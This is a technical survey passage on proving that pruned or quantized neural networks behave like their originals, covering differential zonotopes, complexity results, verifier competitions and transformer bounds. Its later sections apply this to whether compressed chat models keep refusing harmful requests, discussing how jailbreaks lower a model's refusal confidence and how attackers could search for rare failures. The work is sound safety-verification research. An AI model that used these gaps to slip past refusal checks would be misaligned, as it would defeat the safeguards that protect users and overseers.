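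Their tool, VeryDiff, propagates three zonotopes through the layers together: one for the original, one for the build, and a differential zonotope for the difference between them. It handles weights essentially as ReluDiff does. At a ReLU, six of the nine cases need no new symbol beyond those in the two networks' own zonotopes. The other three, which have a bound in the table above, each add one symbol to the differential zonotope.

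In the running example, the input x is e₁, and the difference before ReLU is 0.03e₁. After ReLU, it is 0.015e₁ + 0.015e₂, where e₂ is the new symbol. This gives the same band as NeuroDiff's rule. Without a differential zonotope, the tool would have to subtract the build's zonotope from the original's. Each of those has its own symbol for the ReLU error, so the two symbols can't cancel, and the computed difference ranges from −0.515 to 0.53.

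The final check computes the largest value a zonotope can reach, which is its center plus the sizes of all its multipliers, and the smallest, which is the center minus those sizes. Here the center is zero and the sizes sum to 0.03, so the networks are ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.03. VeryDiff does this for every output. If any output's range is too wide, it halves the range of one input and starts again on both halves. It chooses which input to split by estimating each input's direct effect on the outputs and its indirect effect through undecided neurons.

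Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, the fastest tool in a 2024 competition for neural network verifiers. α,β-CROWN analyzes one network at a time, so they merged each pair into a single network. The compressed networks were made by pruning, and they limited each query to two minutes on one processor thread.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
| Hidden neurons in the original | 300 | 200 |
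| Neurons pruned | 5% to 30% | 5% |
| ε | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Queries | 306 | 701 |
| Proved by VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| Proved by α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Proved by VeryDiff without the differential zonotope | 149 | 23 |
| Disproved by VeryDiff | 153 | 62 |
| Disproved by α,β-CROWN | 150 | 110 |

Tracking the difference with a differential zonotope had almost no effect on the results for the ACAS Xu networks. They have only five inputs, so the tool can divide the input region finely enough to make up for loose bounds. The digit networks have 784 inputs, too many for this to work, and the differential zonotope raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, probably because it first searches for them with methods borrowed from attacks on image classifiers.

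VeryDiff disproved half of the ACAS Xu queries. In those cases, the pruned network's output differs from the original's by more than 0.05 for some input in the region, so no better tool could prove ε-equivalence. Removing neurons changes a network far more than reducing its weights to 16 bits does, so ε-equivalence is less likely to hold.

Proofs are even rarer when a network is retrained after pruning. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit-recognition networks, then restored nearly all of their accuracy with further training. Of 3,200 queries about these networks, VeryDiff proved 484 and disproved 310, leaving three-quarters undecided. Without the differential zonotope, it proved 106.

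### Exact encodings and the limits of speed

Another approach turns the whole question into an optimization problem. For an undecided neuron whose sum x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ x − l·(1 − s),

where s is a switch that can only be 0 or 1. With s = 1, the conditions force y = x, and with s = 0 they force y = 0, so together they describe ReLU exactly. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which are problems that combine ordinary numbers with such switches, then looks for the input that makes the two networks differ the most. If that difference is at most ε, the networks are ε-equivalent.

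This method doesn't require the networks to have matching neurons, so in principle it also works for a distilled student with a different number of layers, but it is slow. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues reported that MILPEquiv, which uses this method, worked well on small cases, such as two digit-recognition networks with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU neurons in total. Their own method also handles networks of different shapes. It passes sets of inputs through one network and then the other, splitting a set whenever a neuron could be active for some of its inputs and inactive for others. In the 2024 comparison, their method proved 37 of the ACAS Xu queries and none of the MNIST ones, while MILPEquiv proved 16 of the ACAS Xu queries.

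Finding the largest difference between two networks' outputs is hard because each neuron can be on or off. Once every neuron is fixed in one state, both networks are linear functions, and standard methods find the largest difference quickly. But n undecided neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns, so two ACAS Xu networks, with 600 hidden neurons between them, have up to 2^600.

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. For ε-equivalence, the evidence for "no" is an input on which the networks' outputs differ too much. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Teuber and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether any input in a region leads a single network to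 an output with certain properties, which was already known to be NP-complete. They construct a second network that differs from the first by at least ε exactly when such an input exists. A fast method for deciding ε-equivalence would therefore also solve the single-network problem quickly.

No tool can settle every ε-equivalence query in time polynomial in the size of the networks unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable. This limit applies to the worst case, and the ACAS Xu proofs show that many real queries are much easier. Still, it means that progress has to come from using what the two networks being compared have in common.

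### Quantized networks

The proofs for 16-bit weights treat the build as an ordinary network with slightly different weights. But many quantized networks also round the values that pass between layers, which adds differences that comparing weights doesn't reveal. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a method for quantized networks that proves bounds on the quantization error, the difference between the outputs of the original network and its quantized build. The method is sound and, unlike VeryDiff, also complete, which means it settles every query given enough time. In experiments with several bit widths, *QEBVerif* also found signs that networks become less robust to small input changes as the quantization error grows.

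Low precision doesn't make verification fundamentally easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a single network can produce an output with given properties. If linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs, the problem is NP-complete both for networks with exact weights and for quantized networks with a fixed precision.

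Alsmann and colleagues find that the problem is NP-complete if the network is already stored at a fixed precision, even when the properties are bit-vector specifications. These specifications can refer to the individual bits of a number and describe much more complicated sets than linear inequalities can. A 2021 result that used them seemed to show that quantization makes the problem harder. It proved PSPACE-hardness, which means the problem is at least as hard as anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Alsmann and colleagues argue that many readers misunderstood this result, which applies when the exact network and the number format are separate parts of the input.

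### Reusing the original's proof

A developer who has already proved a property of the original model can sometimes reuse that work to verify a compressed version. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for quantized and pruned models. The method shows that the compressed version shares a particular property with the original, for example that a certain score is always the highest within some input region, but it doesn't prove ε-equivalence.

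Their solver looks for a violation of the property by assuming that one neuron after another is on or off. Each branch ends when its assumptions contradict each other or rule out a violation. Often only a few of the assumptions are responsible. For example, if a branch assumes that three neurons are off, and the first being off is enough to rule out a violation, that single assumption is a minimal unsat core. Such a core is a set of assumptions that can't all hold in a violation, but could if any one of them were dropped. When verifying the build, the solver takes each core from the original's proof and checks whether it still holds with the new weights. If it does, the solver can skip every branch that contains it.

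Cores were more likely to remain valid after quantization than after pruning. For quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores remained valid in every case, and all of them did in about 17% of cases. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit networks, at least 80% of the cores remained valid in 47% of cases, but fewer than 20% did in 17% of cases. Reuse was on average 14 times as fast as solving from scratch for the ACAS Xu networks and nine times as fast for the digit networks, excluding queries on which both methods ran out of time. In three of the pruned cases, reuse was much slower.

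The digit networks had at most 200 hidden neurons, and the comparison was with Li and Li's own basic solver, not a leading tool. The idea is promising for developers who release many builds of one original model, since they would need to compute the first proof only once. But it requires a complete proof for the original, which takes the most computation.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

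Most of these tools prove statements about networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but in practice networks round the result of every operation. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Suppose one network computes the first sum, another computes the second, and both then subtract 100. In exact arithmetic both output 0.8, and a tool could correctly prove that the difference is zero. On the machine, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

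Alsmann and colleagues warn that ignoring finite precision can have severe consequences. Rounding in the verification tools themselves is a separate problem. ReluDiff uses outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so that its own arithmetic never makes a range too narrow. Rounding can also cause errors in linear program solvers. When two neurons are nearly identical, only a tiny region of inputs turns one on and the other off, and a solver may wrongly report that this region is empty. Teuber and colleagues' 2021 tool therefore confirms every such result with exact fractions before discarding a branch.

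Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the tool, but not for those that occur when the networks run. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues pointed out that no available equivalence tool, including their own, comes with a rigorous argument that its proofs hold for floating-point arithmetic, which computers normally use. This matters most when the two networks are very similar, because rounding errors can then be as large as the difference being bounded. Teuber and colleagues therefore excluded from their evaluation the networks with 16-bit weights, on which ReluDiff and NeuroDiff had done so well.

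## Proving that the answer stays the same

When a language model refuses a request, it produces one output instead of another, such as "I" instead of "Sure". Top-1 equivalence, which requires the original and compressed models to rank the same output highest, is therefore closer to what a safety tester wants than a limit on how far the logits move. *CEG4N* (2022) uses top-1 equivalence as the condition a quantized network must meet.

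For a language model, the first token of the reply is the simplest stand-in for the decision to refuse. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces refusal to a single output token because this takes little compute. It checks this simplification by comparing replies to harmful requests that the model refused with replies to successful jailbreak versions. In about 10% of cases, both replies began with the same word. A proof about the first token alone would miss a change from refusing to complying in such cases, so a proof would have to cover later tokens too.

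### Checking every pair of outputs

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding whether two ReLU networks are top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete. ε-equivalence is also coNP-complete, so comparing only the networks' first choices doesn't make the worst case any easier. They again start from the single-network problem and construct two networks whose first choices differ exactly on the inputs that solve it. Because a tie doesn't count as a different choice, they first had to show that the single-network problem stays just as hard when all its conditions are strict inequalities.

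VeryDiff can check ε-equivalence from the range of the difference between the two networks' outputs, but that range isn't enough to check top-1 equivalence. For that, it solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, for every ordered pair of outputs. For "refuse" and "comply", the constraints are that the original network ranks "refuse" first and that the two networks' outputs differ by no more than the computed bounds allow. The solution is the largest amount by which "comply" could beat "refuse" in the modified network. If that amount is zero or less for every pair, the networks are top-1 equivalent on the region. A classifier for ten digits needs at most 90 such programs, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about ten billion.

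### Why bounds on the difference don't help

VeryDiff did slightly worse on top-1 equivalence with difference bounds than without them. Teuber and colleagues had expected a gain similar to the large one the bounds gave for ε-equivalence.

| Digit networks | Queries | Proved with difference bounds | Proved without | Disproved with | Disproved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of neurons pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
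| 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

The bounds take time to compute, and without them the tool can spend that time dividing the input region more finely.

On their own, these bounds can't prove that the build refuses wherever the original does. A model refuses when its lead, meaning its logit for "refuse" minus its logit for "comply", is above zero. Suppose a tool has proved that the build's lead is always within 0.5 of the original's. If nothing else is known about the original, its lead could be barely above zero where it refuses. The build's lead could then be almost as low as −0.5, and the build would comply. Tightening the bound to 0.01 doesn't solve the problem, because the original's lead could be smaller than 0.01, and the build's could still be negative.

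Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every method based on difference bounds, whatever shapes it uses to describe the ranges. The bounds are useful only when the condition on the original is stricter than the one on the build. For example, if the original is required to lead by at least 0.6 and the build's lead is within 0.5 of the original's, the build still leads by at least 0.1.

A tool can still prove top-1 equivalence by analyzing each network separately, for example in a small region around one image where both networks output the same digit throughout. Larger regions usually include part of the original network's decision boundary, where its top two outputs tie. Compression moves this boundary slightly, and the two networks give different answers on inputs between its old and new positions. Top-1 equivalence is therefore usually false on large regions, so even a better tool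 could not prove it.

### Requiring a confident original

δ-top-1 equivalence provides the stricter condition, because it covers only inputs on which the original gives its first choice a probability of at least δ. All rivals together then have a probability of at most 1 − δ, so the first choice is at least δ / (1 − δ) times as likely as any one of them. With a softmax at temperature 1, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. The first choice therefore leads every rival by at least

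ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or 2.20. The lead can shrink by at most 2ε, so the answer stays the same for any ε below 1.10.

| δ | Smallest possible lead | The answer is safe if ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

VeryDiff adds the required lead to its linear programs as a condition on the original. The build only has to rank the same output first. With two outputs, this condition is equivalent to the confidence threshold. With more outputs, it also admits some inputs on which the original's confidence is below the threshold. For example, an output that leads each of four rivals by 2.20 may have a probability of only 69%. The proofs remain sound, but the tool sometimes reports a counterexample that the definition excludes.

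Deciding δ-top-1 equivalence is still coNP-hard. Teuber and colleagues proved this by adapting their construction so that the original model gives its first choice a probability of exactly δ on every input.

### Particle jets and rice grains

Teuber and colleagues tested the idea on networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, into five classes. Such networks have to be small because they would need to decide in real time which collisions to keep. The four original networks had 40 to 160 hidden neurons. The researchers removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and trained the networks a little further, producing 40 smaller networks. They then tried to prove each one equivalent to its original for five region sizes and eight values of δ, a total of 1,600 queries.

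VeryDiff proved 77 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, the leading single-network verifier. On the queries both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 324.5×. Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had real counterexamples. In 13 of the 40 builds, accuracy had fallen from about 75% to below 50%, so many of these failures are unsurprising.

VeryDiff proved 73 queries without difference bounds, so most of its advantage over α,β-CROWN came from something else. The bounds mattered more for the useful values of δ. VeryDiff proved seven queries only with the bounds, all with δ between 0.9 and 0.9999. It proved three only without them, all with δ = 0.9999999, which excludes almost every input. On one small network, VeryDiff with the bounds proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without them, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

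In a second test, Teuber and colleagues used networks that tell two varieties of rice apart. Difference bounds raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 when the networks were only pruned, but only from 339 to 347 when they were also retrained. The speedups were largest where the weights had changed least. That should favor quantization, which usually changes each weight only slightly, but these tests covered only pruned networks.

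A smaller δ covers more inputs but makes the proof take longer. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, apply the same lead condition to one network with two slightly different inputs. They observe that networks are typically unsure near the boundary between two answers, so excluding unsure inputs makes it possible to prove a property over a large region. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, their tool took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7. At 0.6, it reached no result within two hours.

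Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker property, which counts a changed answer as a violation only if the network is confident both times. They argue that a system can reject low-confidence answers or pass them to a person. This makes sense for a classifier with a human operator, but a chat model normally produces its next token even when its confidence is low. For refusal, the weaker property would allow a build to comply with a dangerous request as long as it did so with low confidence.

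### Agreement on a fraction of a region

SimCert, the method of Li and colleagues, relaxes the requirement differently, by letting the outputs differ by more than ε on a small part of the region. Like ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, it tracks the difference through the layers. It ends with lower and upper bounds on the true difference, both linear in the inputs. It then treats the input as a random point in the region and calculates how likely both bounds are to stay within ε.

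Layer-by-layer tracking requires every neuron in the original to have a counterpart in the build, but pruning removes some of those counterparts. SimCert uses zero-padding, which puts each pruned neuron back into the build with its output fixed at zero. This doesn't change what the build computes. If the remaining weights are unchanged, differences arise only where the original has a working neuron and the build has a zero. Teuber and colleagues also mention filling out the thinner layer with zeros.

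The new part of SimCert is its probability calculation. Earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the width K of a random quantity's range. It says the chance that the quantity exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t² / K²). SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance σ² into account and gives a limit of exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)), where M is the largest possible deviation from the average. This limit is often lower when the values cluster near their average, as Li and colleagues expect compression errors to do.

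In their example, the input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The lower formula averages −0.45, so it breaks the limit if it falls another 0.05. Working through both inequalities gives these figures:

| | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lower formula is below −0.5 | at most 0.857 | at most 0.743 | 0.222 |
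| Chance that the upper formula is above 0.5 | at most 0.004 | at most 0.021 | 0 |
| Guaranteed probability that the difference is within 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.236 | 0.778 |

Bernstein's inequality raises the guaranteed probability from 0.139 to 0.236, although it is worse for the upper formula. Both guarantees are far below the 0.778 calculated directly from the two formulas. Direct calculation is easy with one input but harder with hundreds, so general inequalities are useful.

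The largest test used a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons that sorts small color photographs into ten classes. Li and colleagues pruned it and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. They then measured the certified radius, which is how much the pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1) can change before the guarantee fails.

| Pruned | ε | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99% (Hoeffding) | Radius for 99.99% (SimCert) |
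|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Guaranteeing the answer for 99.99% of the region enlarged the radius by 9% to 20% compared with a proof for every input. The radius rises again at 15% pruning, probably because Li and colleagues also allowed a larger ε. SimCert also had a larger radius than Hoeffding at the same 99.99% level on two digit-recognition networks with layers of 1,024 neurons. The radius was 0.032 instead of 0.021 for the three-layer network, and 0.017 instead of 0.012 for the four-layer network.

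SimCert certifies that the two models' outputs are close, but not that their first choices match. If it certifies an ε of 1 for every logit on 99.99% of a region, the lead condition implies that, on those inputs, the compressed model keeps every first choice to which the original gives a probability of at least 90%. But the remaining 0.01% may consist entirely of inputs on which the original is confident.

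### Refusals the original is unsure about

When applied to single tokens, δ-top-1 equivalence doesn't cover some prompts that the original model almost always refuses. Suppose the model begins its reply with "I" 48% of the time and "Sorry" 47% of the time, and both openings always lead to a refusal. It refuses at least 95% of the time, but no first token reaches the threshold of δ = 0.9, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

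Grouping the tokens by whether they open a refusal solves this. If no logit changes by more than ε, the odds of a refusing opening against all other openings change by at most a factor of e^(2ε). If those odds start at 95 to 5, a refusing opening remains more likely than not for any ε below 1.47.

Jailbreaks are a more serious problem because they tend to lower the original model's confidence. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that, in almost all cases, models were clearly less confident in their first token on jailbreak prompts than on benign ones. One explanation it suggests is that a safety-trained model keeps some resistance to harmful requests even when a jailbreak succeeds. The pattern is strong enough that the method in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) detects jailbreaks using only the probabilities of the first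 few output tokens.

Suppose the original model refuses a plain request for a poison recipe with 99.9% probability, and a jailbreak version of the same request with 70%. A guarantee with δ = 0.9 covers the plain request but not the jailbreak. A build that complied with every jailbreak of this kind could still be δ-top-1 equivalent to the original. Lowering δ to 0.7 would include the jailbreak, but it would require an ε below 0.42 and a harder proof. The original can be less confident on a jailbreak than on benign prompts and still be above 0.9, so a tester would have to measure how many known jailbreaks a given δ excludes.

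People who have only the build can't see the original's confidence, so they can't tell which prompts the guarantee covers. A proven bound ε on how much any score differs between the two models would help, because whenever the build's first choice leads by more than 2ε, the original must make the same choice.

### Volume and real prompts

SimCert's fraction has a fairly clear meaning for images. Pixel values are evenly spaced, so a region's volume is roughly proportional to the number of possible images in it, although most of them look like noise. Prompts of a given length, however, are a finite set of isolated points in a continuous space, so together they have zero volume. In principle, a build could therefore disagree with its original on every real prompt and still agree on 99.99% of a region that contains them all.

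Measuring agreement on sampled prompts avoids this problem, but it can miss the rare failures that attackers look for. Li and colleagues designed SimCert for systems such as vehicles and robots, whose inputs come mostly from their surroundings. A chat model's inputs come from its users, some of whom want it to fail. If a build fails on one prompt in 10,000, an attacker who tries prompts at random has a 90% chance of finding a failure within about 23,000 attempts. Automated jailbreak methods need fewer attempts if they can use the model's responses to guide the search.

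## How far proofs reach with language models

The largest network in the proofs so far has about 10,000 hidden neurons, while a small chat model has billions of weights. Researchers have proved properties of some large networks, but they have not yet proved that a compressed chat model still refuses the requests that the original refused.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between tools that prove or disprove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 round. The main track had 3,373 queries, each asking whether a property holds for a network on a stated region of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 and won. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

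These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

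α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. The network consists of convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, which verifiers handle well. Some queries allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed slight changes to all 150,528 input values.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 queries unsolved within the 100-second limit for each query. The models have only two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers replaced layer normalization, which language models use, with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so it is much easier to verify. The designers also removed the easiest queries, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

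Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But the benchmark's designers had also removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool that reported every query as proved could get a perfect score. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ACT lost points for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

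In safeNLP, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a much smaller network sorts these lists into two classes. One version detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot. The tools verified only the smaller network and took Sentence-BERT's output as given.

Equivalence queries involve two networks, but the competition's original query language, VNN-LIB 1.0, allowed only one. Researchers worked around this by merging networks, as Teuber and colleagues did for α,β-CROWN. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging stops tools from sharing bounds between copies of a network, and that nobody deploys the merged file. Their new version lets a query declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, or as isomorphic to it, meaning the two have the same structure. To check ε-equivalence, a user declares the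 original and the build, requires their inputs to be equal, and asks for an input on which some output differs by more than ε. If the tool proves that no such input exists, the networks are ε-equivalent.

A query in the new language also specifies the number format, such as 32-bit floating point, which makes clear whether a claim is about exact or rounded arithmetic. Few tools can prove claims about rounded arithmetic. PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

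All 24 main-track benchmarks had VNN-LIB 2.0 versions. The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, in the secondary track, appears to compare collision-avoidance networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the benchmark's 50 queries and disproved the other four. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether any of its networks are compressed.

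### Attention and normalization

Attention is harder to bound than the layers in earlier proofs. For each token, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and multiplies it with the key of every earlier token to get a score for each. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

An attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Suppose a query is 1 + e and a key is 1 − e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − e², which stays between 0.99 and 1. If a tool uses only the separate ranges of the query and the key, its bounds on the product are 0.81 and 1.21, a range 40 times as wide.

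Tracking the difference between two models, as differential verification does, helps less here. With q and k for the query and key, and subscripts o and b for the original and the build, the difference between their scores is

q_o·k_o − q_b·k_b = q_b·(k_o − k_b) + (q_o − q_b)·k_o.

This has the same form as ReluDiff's rule for weights, but ReluDiff multiplies by exactly known weights, while every quantity on the right-hand side here varies with the input.

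Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this multiplication, not the softmax, makes attention hard to verify. Finding the largest output of a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary, but easy if the query is fixed. Ataei also developed a tighter bound that treats the query, keys and values together, and tested it on every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bound was typically four to twenty times as tight as linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. However, it covers only a single head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers.

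Layer normalization causes a similar problem. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which also depends on the input. If the computed range for the standard deviation comes close to zero, the range for the result becomes very wide. However, apart from a learned offset, each output is at most √(d − 1) times a learned multiplier, where d is the length of the list. For GPT-2 small, d is 768 and the square root is 27.7. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ceiling in its proofs. The ceiling stops the bounds from growing without limit, but it applies to every possible input, so a bound that has reached it gives no information about the particular region of inputs being checked.

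Zhang and colleagues have come closest to verifying a whole language model. They check whether GPT-2 small predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. Their method approximates the stack of layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the approximation's error. They have a rigorous formula for this allowance, but in practice they use a smaller value, which they estimate from samples and then double. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases on GPT-2 small and a smaller model and found none. Because samples can miss the worst case, their result is strong evidence but not a proof.

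The method also becomes slow, and its bounds become loose, as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases in one test, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. These tests compare a model with itself on slightly different inputs, whereas comparing an original model with its quantized build would add the rounding error of every weight.

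### Errors that grow with depth

Rounding errors in one layer pass through all later layers. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol, 2026) splits the error after a layer into the error carried over from earlier layers and the error added by rounding that layer's weights, much as ReluDiff does. A worst-case bound multiplies the carried error by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. If that factor is 1.5 in every layer, the bound on a carried error grows about 430,000-fold over 32 layers. Real errors grow far less, because they rarely point in the direction that a layer stretches most, and the bound assumes that they do so in every layer.

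Houache and colleagues therefore measure how much the layers stretch errors on sample data. They compute a running total that is never smaller than the true error, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the inputs. For any chosen probability δ,

chance that the final error exceeds μ + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ δ.

The limit is about ten standard deviations above the mean when δ is 1%, and 1,000 when δ is one in a million. The formula needs the true mean and variance, and Houache and colleagues note that estimates from calibration data don't automatically give the same guarantee. Their experiments used image models. Chat models raise another problem, because jailbreaks don't come from the same distribution as the calibration text.

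Some quantized models also round the values that pass between layers. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that rounding the full list of values after every layer adds an error that grows in proportion to the number of layers. The rounding can also erase the layers' changes. For example, if 250 layers each add 0.004 to a value that starts at zero, the result should be 1, but rounding to the nearest 0.01 after each layer keeps it at zero.

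### Prompts and replies

Prompts are isolated points, so a continuous region of inputs may contain very few of them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing each input number by 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token replaced, so the region contains only one real prompt. Running both models on that prompt would show as much about real prompts as proving that the models agree throughout the region.

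A region large enough to include a reworded prompt consists almost entirely of inputs that no text can produce. The original and compressed models may disagree on some of these inputs, which would make the equivalence false for reasons that don't matter to users. The alternative is to list the allowed word replacements. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case over such a list for a single attention head, but no comparable shortcut exists for a whole model, and ten possible words in each of 20 positions already make 10^20 prompts to check.

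Generating text multiplies the work again, because each new token becomes part of the next input. If a model samples its tokens and has three plausible choices at each of the first ten positions, it can produce 59,049 different openings, and a proof about the whole opening has to cover every partial reply that leads to one of them. Greedy decoding produces a single reply for each prompt, but different prompts in a region can lead to different replies.

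### No formula for refusal

Even a tool that could handle a full chat model would need a precise property to prove. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can write that property as inequalities involving five sensor readings and five scores. Proving that a chat model refuses harmful requests would require exact definitions of "harmful request" and "refusal", and nobody has either. The same question about a poison may come from a toxicologist or a murderer, and a reply may give only part of the recipe for making it.

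A developer could define the harmful requests precisely as a fixed list. But if the list is short enough to run through the model, an ordinary test under greedy decoding shows how the model responds to every request on it, without a proof.

safeNLP instead defines a region for each sentence. Its designers generate rewordings of the sentence, some by changing letters or words and others with a language model. They then take the smallest box that contains the numbers Sentence-BERT produces for them. This has faults in both directions. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, so the 418 proofs don't cover everything a user might write. Most points inside the box correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples may not include a single real mistake.

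Another option is to define refusal by a judge model's label. This definition is formal because the judge is also a network that computes a definite output. But the tool would then have to verify the judge together with the chat model, and the proof would be about the judge's labels. Those labels sometimes differ from people's, so the judge could label every response a refusal even when people would say the build complied with some requests.

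Proving that a compressed model is equivalent to the original would not require defining refusal. But the proof would still apply only to a specified set of inputs, and a set without jailbreaks leaves out the prompts most likely to cause harm.

### Certifying a compressed cache while the model runs

Rigorous bounds exist for full-size models when the claim is narrow. Two recent systems bound the error from quantizing the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. They check each attention head on the actual input each time the model generates a token, so they don't have to cover a region of prompts. Each check covers only one operation, so the error bounds don't multiply from layer to layer.

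*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a system that keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in the graphics processor's memory and the 16-bit originals in the computer's main memory. From the rounding scales and the current query, the system computes Δ, the largest possible error in any attention score. It then fetches 16-bit keys for the parts of the text that receive 99.5% of the estimated attention. The true share of attention that falls on the remaining 8-bit keys is at most e^(2Δ) × 0.5%, or about 0.6% when Δ is 0.1. To bound the error from the 4-bit values, the system multiplies each block's share of attention by the largest rounding error in that block and adds up the results.

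When errors are large, the system can fetch more 16-bit keys, fetch 16-bit values for the blocks that contribute most error, recompute one head from the originals, or recompute the whole layer with the standard program. Recomputing the whole layer gives exactly the result that the layer would produce with an uncompressed cache. However, the rules for when to take each step are heuristic, and by default the system reports the total error in the values but doesn't enforce a limit on it.

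Calver's compressed cache takes up 56% of the usual space on the graphics processor, but the system also keeps the uncompressed originals in main memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system matched an uncompressed cache in language modeling and in finding facts in long texts. With default settings, it lost some accuracy on short texts in tasks that depend heavily on exact values.

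Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, found Calver's bound too cautious to be useful. They measure error as the total variation between the exact and compressed attention weights, and at every limit up to 0.2, Calver's bound permitted no compression at all. Their own system stores a short summary of each key's rounding error. Combined with the current query, it gives c_t, a limit on the error in the score of token t. Then

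total variation ≤ ½(A² − 1), where A = Σ p_t exp(c_t),

and p_t is the compressed cache's attention weight for token t. If c_t is 0.05 for every token, total variation is at most 0.053. At 0.55, the bound reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions and therefore useless.

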